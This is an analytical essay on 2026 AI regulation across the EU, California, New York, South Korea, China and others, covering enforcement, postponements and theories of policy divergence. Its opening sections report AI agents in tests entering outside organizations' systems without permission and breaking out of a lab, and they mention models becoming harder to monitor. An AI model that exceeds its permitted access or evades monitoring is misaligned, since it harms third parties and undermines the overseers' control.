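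On several occasions in 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic, often in tests, got into outside organizations' systems or used them without permission. On 7 September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had submitted an incident report about a case involving an Austrian website. The Act requires reports of serious incidents without undue delay. OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about the case for weeks before the company acknowledged it publicly, but Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier would not say when the report arrived. Without that date, and without knowing whether the case counted as serious, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI broke the rule.

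On 11 September Regnier told journalists that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the European Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen thinks a recall is unlikely but notes that the Commission had not publicly raised the possibility before in connection with specific incidents. The Commission also called a special meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss loss of control.

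Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating both companies. According to Constantin's account of the report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen confirmed the same day that the Office had sent requests about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, but did not name the companies.

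In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are getting technically harder to monitor. If developers are losing the ability to monitor their models, the risk assessments they send to the Commission will become less reliable.

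By early December 2026, the EU was not publicly known to have opened a formal proceeding that could end in a fine, or to have ordered any company to change, restrict or withdraw a model. As far as is known, the investigation Euronews described consists of requests for information. California's attorney general had gone further by then and sued OpenAI, though mainly under laws much older than the state's AI safety act.

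### Does the Act cover a model that escapes during testing?

The Commission's case may depend on the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market. Constantin reports that lawyers read the exemption as putting testing outside the Act. On that reading, the Act would not cover an agent that broke out of a laboratory and attacked another company if its developer had not yet released the model.

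There is a good argument that the exemption does not cover everything that happens before release. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that come from developing a model as well as from selling or using it, and the word "development" would add very little if all pre-release work were exempt. The argument is strongest for a company that runs tests on a model with systemic risk that it already sells, since that model is already on the market. OpenAI confirmed that its flagship model Sol was one of the two involved in the Hugging Face attack. The argument looks much weaker for a model that nobody outside the company has ever used.

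Only the EU's courts can settle the question, and they can do so only if a company challenges a Commission decision. If the lawyers Constantin cites are right, EU law has the same kind of gap as California's, whose definition of an incident left out the Hugging Face attack. The most worrying failures of 2026 would then have fallen outside two of the world's strictest frontier AI laws, because neither set of lawmakers had expected a model to do so much harm before its release.

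### Too weak or too heavy

Critics who want stronger enforcement complain about how Brussels learned of the Hugging Face attack. "We learned of it from a corporate blog," Brando Benifei, the Parliament's lead member on AI, told The Next Web. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI thought everyone had been lucky and should not rely on luck again. In an open letter in November, three civil society groups, two members of Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use all the EU's powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to check what companies report about their compute and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on the providers' own declarations.

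The point about verification is the strongest. A regulator that collects answers without checking them will find companies that describe their problems badly before it finds those that hide them well. The complaint about speed is less convincing, because the AI Office sent its first requests within three weeks, and four months is a short time for a new regulator to build a case that would survive in court. But Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* argues that the Office's choices in its first months will shape whether providers treat the code of practice as a serious framework or a voluntary gesture. If the November questions lead to nothing, providers may be more likely to dismiss the code.

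Business groups' complaints about too much regulation are mostly about a different part of the law. According to Niestadt, European telecommunications companies wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were ready, and other industry associations warned of overlapping duties under the AI Act and product safety law. Small companies asked more for guidance and support than for changes to the law. Consumer and digital rights groups firmly opposed the delay, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, called the wider package "an unprecedented attack on digital rights".

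Both complaints can therefore be right. A hospital supplier can face confusing paperwork for a diagnostic program while 36 people try to supervise the world's most capable models. In 2026 the EU did more about the supplier's problem, giving makers of high-risk systems at least another year to comply. It kept the rules for models but did not yet give the AI Office the staff that EU lawmakers had asked for.

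## What distinguished the jurisdictions that diverged

By December 2026, at least seven jurisdictions had kept or adopted binding AI rules while the US federal government loosened its own: the European Union, California, New York, South Korea, China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. Illinois, which had a frontier AI law by October, would be the eighth, but the table applies the five questions only to the first seven. The EU has two rows because it kept one part of its law on schedule and postponed another.

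| Rule | Adopted | Binding? | Covers an existing frontier model? | Enforced by December 2026? | Attempts to weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 2024 | Yes | Yes | Formal requests for information, no known fine | Failed; dates unchanged |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2024 | Yes, from December 2027 | No | Not yet in force | Succeeded in part; start postponed |
| California, SB 53 | September 2025 | Yes | Almost certainly | No known fine; lawsuit mainly under older laws | Preemption failed; legislators narrowed the bill before passage |
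| New York, RAISE Act | December 2025 | Yes, from January 2027 | Not yet | Not yet in force | Preemption failed; governor had it rewritten |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | December 2024 | Yes, with fines suspended | Doubtful | No known case | Start date unchanged; grace period of at least a year |
| China, filing and labeling rules | 2023 and 2025 | Yes | Yes, mainly for content | Yes, on a large scale | No known attempt |
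| Vietnam, AI law | December 2025 | Yes | Only products built on one | No known case | No known attempt |
| Kazakhstan, AI law | November 2025 | Yes | Only products built on one | No known case | No known attempt |

### From seven jurisdictions to one

All seven jurisdictions have a rule that a public authority can enforce, at least on paper. Only the EU, California and China had duties in force that applied to an existing frontier model. New York will probably join them on 1 January 2027. South Korea may already belong with them, but outsiders can't check whether any model meets its criteria. Vietnam and Kazakhstan regulate products built on frontier models, not the models themselves.

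Of these jurisdictions, only the EU and China have enforced their rules. The EU's enforcement has been of the mildest kind. Mätzler notes that the AI Office titled its August letters "Simple request for information", though he did not find them easy to answer. China has enforced its rules on a huge scale, but almost always over content. Only the EU has enforced rules that address catastrophic misuse or loss of control, and it has not issued a fine or ordered a change to a model under them.

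*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a more detailed study of individual provisions on general-purpose AI as of 30 July 2026. It excluded the United States and China and covered jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and half of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provision of their own in force, including France and Germany, which rely on EU law. Outside the EU, only South Korea had chosen to put binding duties on the providers of general-purpose models.

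The number of documents a government publishes, or of AI institutions it sets up, is a poor guide to how strict it is. Schwab and colleagues counted 44 relevant provisions in the United Kingdom, more than in almost any other jurisdiction. Twelve were binding, and none of those placed a duty on providers of general-purpose models. Of the 31 bodies that governments in the sample had created or proposed specifically for AI, four had enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies, and a Kenyan office that exists only in a bill.

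Counting only binding rules leaves out other ways that countries influence AI companies. In *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) argue for comparing a country's whole portfolio of laws, guidance, institutions and funding, because looking only at its best-known document can miss both strengths and gaps. In Japan, for example, companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", according to an interviewee who spoke to Schwab and colleagues, and companies that want government contracts have a further reason to comply. Soft law can therefore change behavior as much as a statute does. But a ministry can withdraw its guidance without a vote in parliament, so guidance offers less protection when a new government wants a different policy.

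### Laws that already existed in January 2025

The clearest difference was whether a jurisdiction had enacted binding AI rules before Trump returned to office. The EU, South Korea and China had, and none of them repealed those rules. The United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and Brazil had only bills, proposals or promises, and none had turned them into law by December 2026.

*Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) offers an explanation. It calls a process path dependent if each step in one direction makes it harder to switch to another. Its example is an urn that holds one red ball and one black one. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. The first draw is equally likely to be red or black. If it is red, the chance of red on the second draw is two thirds, and after a second red it is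 three quarters. The full urn can end up with almost any proportion of red. The first few draws, which are mostly luck, affect that proportion the most, because late draws hardly change the mix.

People and organizations invest in existing political arrangements, so they lose more if those arrangements change. Pierson argues that legislators also deliberately make laws hard to undo because they expect their opponents to hold power one day. Politicians' short time horizons discourage change too, since the burdens of switching come at once while the benefits often go to a successor.

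Trump ended Biden's reporting requirement by signing an order, fifteen months after Biden had created it. The EU's AI Act is harder to change, because the Commission has to propose an amendment and the Parliament and the national governments have to agree on the text. Timing mattered too. South Korea's Assembly passed its Act in December 2024, so the country already had a law when American policy changed. Canada's bill lapsed the following month because the prime minister resigned, and Canada would have had to start again.

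The EU nevertheless amended its Act within about eight months of the Commission's proposal, so a law that is hard to repeal can still be changed. Pierson's theory does help explain why the EU delayed high-risk rules rather than the model rules. Companies had already started to organize their safety work around the model rules, but most high-risk rules had not taken effect, so delaying them wasted less existing work.

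Inertia can't explain the laws that California, New York, Vietnam and Kazakhstan adopted after January 2025. It may not explain why earlier laws survived either. Places with strong support for AI rules probably legislated earlier, and the same support could have protected their laws afterward, even if they were easy to repeal.

### Markets that developers will not leave

A government can regulate more confidently if companies cannot afford to leave. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, described how the EU spreads its rules around the world without needing other governments to cooperate. Companies follow EU rules in order to sell to Europeans, and often find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere. In an interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, gave five conditions for this effect:

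- a large consumer market;
- institutions with the capacity to regulate it;
- the political will to write strict rules;
- a target that cannot easily move away, such as consumers, who are less mobile than capital;
- production that companies cannot cheaply divide, so that they make one version for every market.

Bradford's theory explains how EU rules spread but not why the EU keeps them. Market size matters for both. Developers can't credibly threaten to withdraw from the EU if they can't afford to lose their European customers. Britain has a smaller market, and its business secretary rejected a frontier law partly because he feared the country would lose access to the best models.

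Market size is a poor general explanation for which jurisdictions adopted binding rules. Vietnam and Kazakhstan both did, although a developer could leave either market at little cost. Japan and Brazil have large markets but no binding rule on frontier developers. Market size better explains which rules have force. The EU, China and California, the three places with duties in force for an existing frontier model, are all very large economies.

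In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) applied Bradford's theory to the Commission's first draft of the AI Act. They distinguished a de facto effect, in which companies offer EU-compliant products elsewhere, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar rules. They expected both for parts of the Act, and thought the de facto effect especially likely for some high-risk products, such as medical devices and certain systems for managing workers. They were more tentative about foundation models, which are general models that companies use to build other products, because the draft had no specific requirements for them.

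The EU has since begun to enforce its rules on general-purpose models but postponed its high-risk rules, so the rules Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident about have not yet had a chance to spread. Vietnam is a clear example of the de jure effect, since its law borrows many concepts from the EU. Like the EU, California and South Korea use training compute to define which models their laws cover, but their threshold is ten times as high.

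It is unclear whether frontier models meet Bradford's condition that production be hard to divide. Schwab and colleagues describe arguments on both sides. A developer can sell the same model everywhere and give the fuller documentation only to European customers, which costs little because the expensive part, building the model, is already done. But the EU code's safety measures mostly apply to the model itself, and making a different version for each market would be expensive.

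How much the EU's rules benefit people in other countries depends on the duty. A company can send a detailed risk report to Brussels and publish only a summary in California, but it can't limit protection of a model's weights to Europe, because a stolen copy works anywhere. The EU's security requirements should therefore benefit people elsewhere more than its documentation requirements do. A company could also release a model in Europe a few months later than elsewhere, in which case Europeans would get the safer product after everyone else had already taken the risk.

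### Home industries and the case of California

A government with no frontier developers of its own has less to lose by regulating them. This fits the EU, where the model rules mostly affect foreign companies. Schwab and colleagues report that even France's Mistral falls below the threshold in California's law, based on outside estimates of its training compute. They observe that Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile have drafted some of the most demanding bills in their sample, while countries with more developed AI industries prefer voluntary approaches. None of the four bills has passed, and the researchers leave open whether a larger industry makes governments less ambitious.

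California adopted a binding frontier law even though several of the leading developers are based there, and China also has both a large AI industry and binding rules. The United Kingdom, Canada and Australia have no binding rule on frontier developers, although none of them hosts one under Schwab and colleagues' definition. The presence or absence of a home industry therefore does not explain which jurisdictions adopted binding rules.

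A local AI industry does seem to influence what a law contains. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and before the state passed a narrower law, argued that carefully targeted policy could protect citizens while aligning with other jurisdictions to reduce the burden on developers. California's largest AI companies could follow the narrower law without changing much.

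A local AI industry makes regulation politically difficult, but it also gives a state some power over developers and can make a law easier to enforce once it exists. California can question local employees and seek records from a company's headquarters more easily than a government abroad can. A company can stop selling a product in a small country within days, but moving its researchers out of California would take much longer, and the company would lose many of them.

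### Dependence on the United States

Governments that rely on the United States for trade or defense have more reason to avoid a dispute with it. The United Kingdom fits this explanation, since its government reportedly delayed a bill for fear of an American backlash. Prabhakar and colleagues note that Britain also joined the United States in not signing the 2025 Paris summit declaration. China, which does not need American protection, kept its rules.

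Dependence on the United States does not fully explain which jurisdictions diverged. South Korea relies on it for defense and exports a great deal to it, but South Korea's AI law still took effect on schedule, though the fines were so small that Washington had little reason to object. Vietnam, which also depends heavily on American customers, passed a new law. Australia, another close ally, announced a frontier regulator in November 2026. Within the United States, New York and California kept their laws despite the risk of federal lawsuits and the loss of federal money.

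Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, set a strict standard for claims that one country influenced another's policy. They studied the spread of free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century. In their definition, diffusion occurs when earlier decisions in other countries systematically influence a government's own decisions. They assume that each government decides independently unless a researcher shows otherwise. They describe four ways one country can influence another: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

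To demonstrate coercion, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy, and trace how the pressure worked. The countries that depend most on the country applying the pressure should also be the most likely to give in.

The EU's decision to postpone its high-risk rules meets part of this standard. The EU was certainly under pressure. *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, from the Polish research institute PISM, points to American tariff threats at a time when Europeans also feared a weaker US military presence. It adds that digital companies had increased their annual spending on lobbying in Brussels by more than a third in two years, to €151 million, and that Poland and Denmark were among the governments that favored deregulation.

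In November 2025, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick demanded weaker EU rules for digital markets and online platforms in return for any reduction of the 50 percent tariffs on European steel and aluminum, according to *Thrown under the omnibus*, from the think tank ECFR. World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind* argues that American pressure had support within the Commission and among national governments.

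But Lutnick's demand concerned the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act. In April 2026 another American official, Jacob Helberg, blamed the Digital Markets Act for 90 percent of the problems in EU–US cooperation on AI leadership and competitiveness, World Commerce Review reports. *Is the Brussels Effect Fading*, from the think tank CEPA, notes that the Commission's proposals of November 2025 left both acts unchanged. So the EU refused the changes American officials wanted and postponed other rules. Some Europeans may have hoped that a softer AI Act would satisfy Washington, but that is much harder to prove than a direct concession.

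Competition explains more. According to Simmons and colleagues, a government may loosen a rule it would prefer to keep if a rival has loosened its own and could attract investment as a result. This can happen even if the government is mistaken in believing that investors care. Australia's worries about discouraging innovation and the EU's worries about competitiveness both fit this explanation. To confirm it, a researcher would have to show that countries respond more to their direct rivals than to the most powerful country. If Australia competes with Japan and Singapore for data centers, for instance, their rules should have influenced it more than US rules did. There were too few decisions in 2025 to show this.

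Learning from other countries' results can hardly explain the retreats of 2025. Simmons and colleagues would expect governments learning this way to copy a policy that had visibly succeeded elsewhere, but American deregulation was too recent for anyone to know whether it had worked.

### Regime type and public opinion

Authoritarian government does not seem to explain which jurisdictions have binding AI rules. China, Vietnam and Kazakhstan have such rules and no competitive national elections, but three countries are a poor sample of the world's autocracies. They don't show that authoritarian governments regulate AI more readily because they have less to fear from companies and voters. Schwab and colleagues found 32 relevant provisions in the United Arab Emirates, which is also not a democracy, and none of the federal ones was binding. The EU, California, New York and South Korea are democracies,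 and their laws address catastrophic risks from frontier models more directly than the binding rules of China, Vietnam or Kazakhstan.

Public opinion might explain why democracies differ. Bradford argues that Europeans trust markets less than Americans do and are more willing to regulate before a danger is certain. She also argues that the EU regulates more because the Commission has a small budget, which makes rules its main tool for influencing the economy, and because common rules help create a single European market. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) describes how the EU checks products before sale, while American authorities usually act against harmful conduct afterward. That difference is smaller for frontier models, which companies can release in the EU without prior approval.

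The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* found more visible opposition to deregulation in the EU than in the United States. Over 120 civil society groups signed a letter against the Commission's wider digital package. This did not prevent the delay to the high-risk rules, so the opposition was either too weak or mattered less to lawmakers than businesses' complaints.

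Public opinion also changes too slowly to explain what happened in the United States. The federal reporting requirement ended on 20 January 2025, when a different president took office, and Americans did not change their minds about AI that day. Opinion remains a plausible explanation for the differences between jurisdictions if voters in California and New York wanted AI rules more than other Americans did, or if Koreans wanted them more than Australians. Nobody has properly tested this, which would require surveys with the same questions in each place, repeated over several years.

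### Rules that cost companies little

Companies have little reason to fight a rule that won't cost them much. The maximum fines in South Korea, California and New York are tiny for a frontier developer, and California's SB 53 mainly requires companies to follow their own safety frameworks. Leading developers had already made voluntary safety commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, so some of this work was not new to them.

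The fate of stricter proposals supports this explanation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, New York dropped mandatory outside audits, and the Commission withdrew its directive on AI liability. The versions that survived tended to require less of developers.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models are harder to explain this way, because they carry large fines and took effect despite strong objections. But foreign companies bear most of the cost, and European politicians may care more about who pays than about the total amount.

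A low cost removes a reason to oppose a law, but someone still has to want the law enough to write and pass it. The United Kingdom and Canada could have copied California's law for little money, but neither did.

None of the seven explanations covers every case, and there are too few cases to tell them apart. If each explanation is either true or false of a jurisdiction, there are 2^7 = 128 possible combinations but at most thirteen cases: the EU, California, New York, South Korea, China, Vietnam, Kazakhstan, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, Japan, Taiwan and Brazil. Several explanations also apply to the same jurisdiction. The EU had an existing law, a large market and few frontier developers of its own, so its case alone can't show which mattered most.

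A combination of conditions fits these cases better than any single one. The EU's rules for AI models were already law, their costs fell on a few companies, and those companies had strong reasons to stay in the market. Its rules for high-risk AI systems were also law, but they affected many more European businesses, and the EU postponed them. Britain's planned bill would have affected only a few developers, but it never became law, so the government could abandon it by doing nothing.

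### Why one shock cannot measure a correlation

These comparisons show what governments did when the United States loosened its rules. Whether political risk is correlated across countries also depends on what those governments would have done otherwise. If a country would have retreated anyway, its retreat in 2025 is not evidence that its policy follows America's.

Suppose the United States loosens its AI rules in half of all periods, and another country loosens in 40 percent of those. How strongly the two countries' policies move together depends on how often the other country loosens in the remaining periods. For two yes-or-no events A and B, the correlation is

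[P(A and B) − P(A) × P(B)] ÷ √[P(A) × (1 − P(A)) × P(B) × (1 − P(B))].

A value of 0 means that knowing one country's choice does not help predict the other's, and a value of 1 means they always make the same choice.

If the other country loosens in 30 percent of the remaining periods, it loosens in 35 percent of all periods. Both countries loosen in 0.5 × 0.4 = 20 percent of periods, so the correlation is (0.20 − 0.175) ÷ 0.238, or about 0.10. If the other country loosens in only 5 percent of the remaining periods, its overall rate is 22.5 percent, and the correlation is (0.20 − 0.1125) ÷ 0.209, or about 0.42.

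The record of 2025 fits both, because it contains no period in which the United States kept its rules. Even the 40 percent is uncertain. Of eight democratic jurisdictions outside the United States (the EU, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Brazil), Britain and Australia backed away in 2025 from binding rules they had planned, which is 25 percent. If the EU's later delay of its high-risk rules also counts, the figure is 38 percent. It is also a large assumption that eight jurisdictions in one period can stand in for one jurisdiction over eight periods.

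The difference between 0.10 and 0.42 matters for the worst case, in which every country loosens its rules in the same period. If five countries have these odds and decide independently of one another once they know what the United States has done, the chance that all five loosen together is about 0.5 percent in the 5 percent example. That is roughly nine times what it would be if they had the same overall rate but ignored the United States. In the 30 percent example, American influence raises the chance by only about a fifth.

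In 2023 and 2024, while Biden's executive order on AI was in force, the EU adopted its AI Act, the Korean Assembly and the Brazilian Senate passed AI bills, and the British and Australian governments proposed or promised binding rules. This suggests that other governments' AI policies may be more strongly correlated with American policy. But these governments had few AI rules to loosen at the time, and powerful chatbots could have pushed all of them toward regulation without any American influence.

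Simmons and colleagues distinguish such common shocks from diffusion. *Transnational diffusion*, a review of later research, likewise describes diffusion as a result of countries' dependence on one another, so two governments that react separately to the same event are not an example of it. Mythos and the agent attacks of 2026 may have been a common shock. Common shocks matter as much as American influence for correlated political risk, because both make countries change policy together. Measuring the correlation would take many more changes in American policy, in both directions.

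### Is the divergence only delay?

A skeptic can still see these laws as a slower retreat from regulation. The EU postponed its high-risk rules six days before most of them were due to start. The Washington Examiner's *Europe wrote the AI rulebook Washington is arguing about* described the Omnibus as a regulation "whose only real purpose was to postpone a different European law". South Korea may extend its suspension of fines. There are no publicly known fines under any frontier safety rule.

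Pierson's point about short time horizons supports the skeptic. A politician can take credit for a safety law today and postpone its enforcement, leaving the burden to a successor who faces the same choice at the new deadline. After one postponement, companies also have a reason to ask for another and to delay complying until they know whether they will get it.

Enforcement may be harder still. The researcher Anton Leicht, as summarized by Schwab and colleagues, considers EU enforcement against frontier developers politically fragile. He argues that the EU could regulate foreign technology companies when few people paid attention, and that this is no longer possible. If he is right, the laws have survived so far partly because nobody has enforced them in a way that seriously burdens companies.

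The argument fits South Korea's fines and the EU's high-risk rules well, but not the EU's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission did not delay the general-purpose rules in July 2025, when companies and governments asked it to, or four months later, when it proposed new dates for other parts of the same law. In September a Commission spokesman said the Act was "fully enforced" and no longer "just a set of rules on paper", as Cornelißen reported. That was an exaggeration, because the high-risk rules would not apply for more than a year, but the AI Office had by then sent its first formal requests.

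California and New York are also difficult to describe as cases of delay. Neither state had a frontier safety law in January 2025, so both could have avoided the dispute with Washington by not passing one.

Critics of regulation are not satisfied with the postponement either. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the AI Act overregulates high-risk systems, and calls the Omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real" because they mainly gave Brussels more time. This criticism suggests that the delay does not give the Act's opponents what repeal would.

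Supporters of a repealed rule need a new majority to bring it back, whereas a postponed rule takes effect unless opponents find a new majority to stop it. The EU's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems will begin on 2 December 2027 unless lawmakers agree on another amendment.
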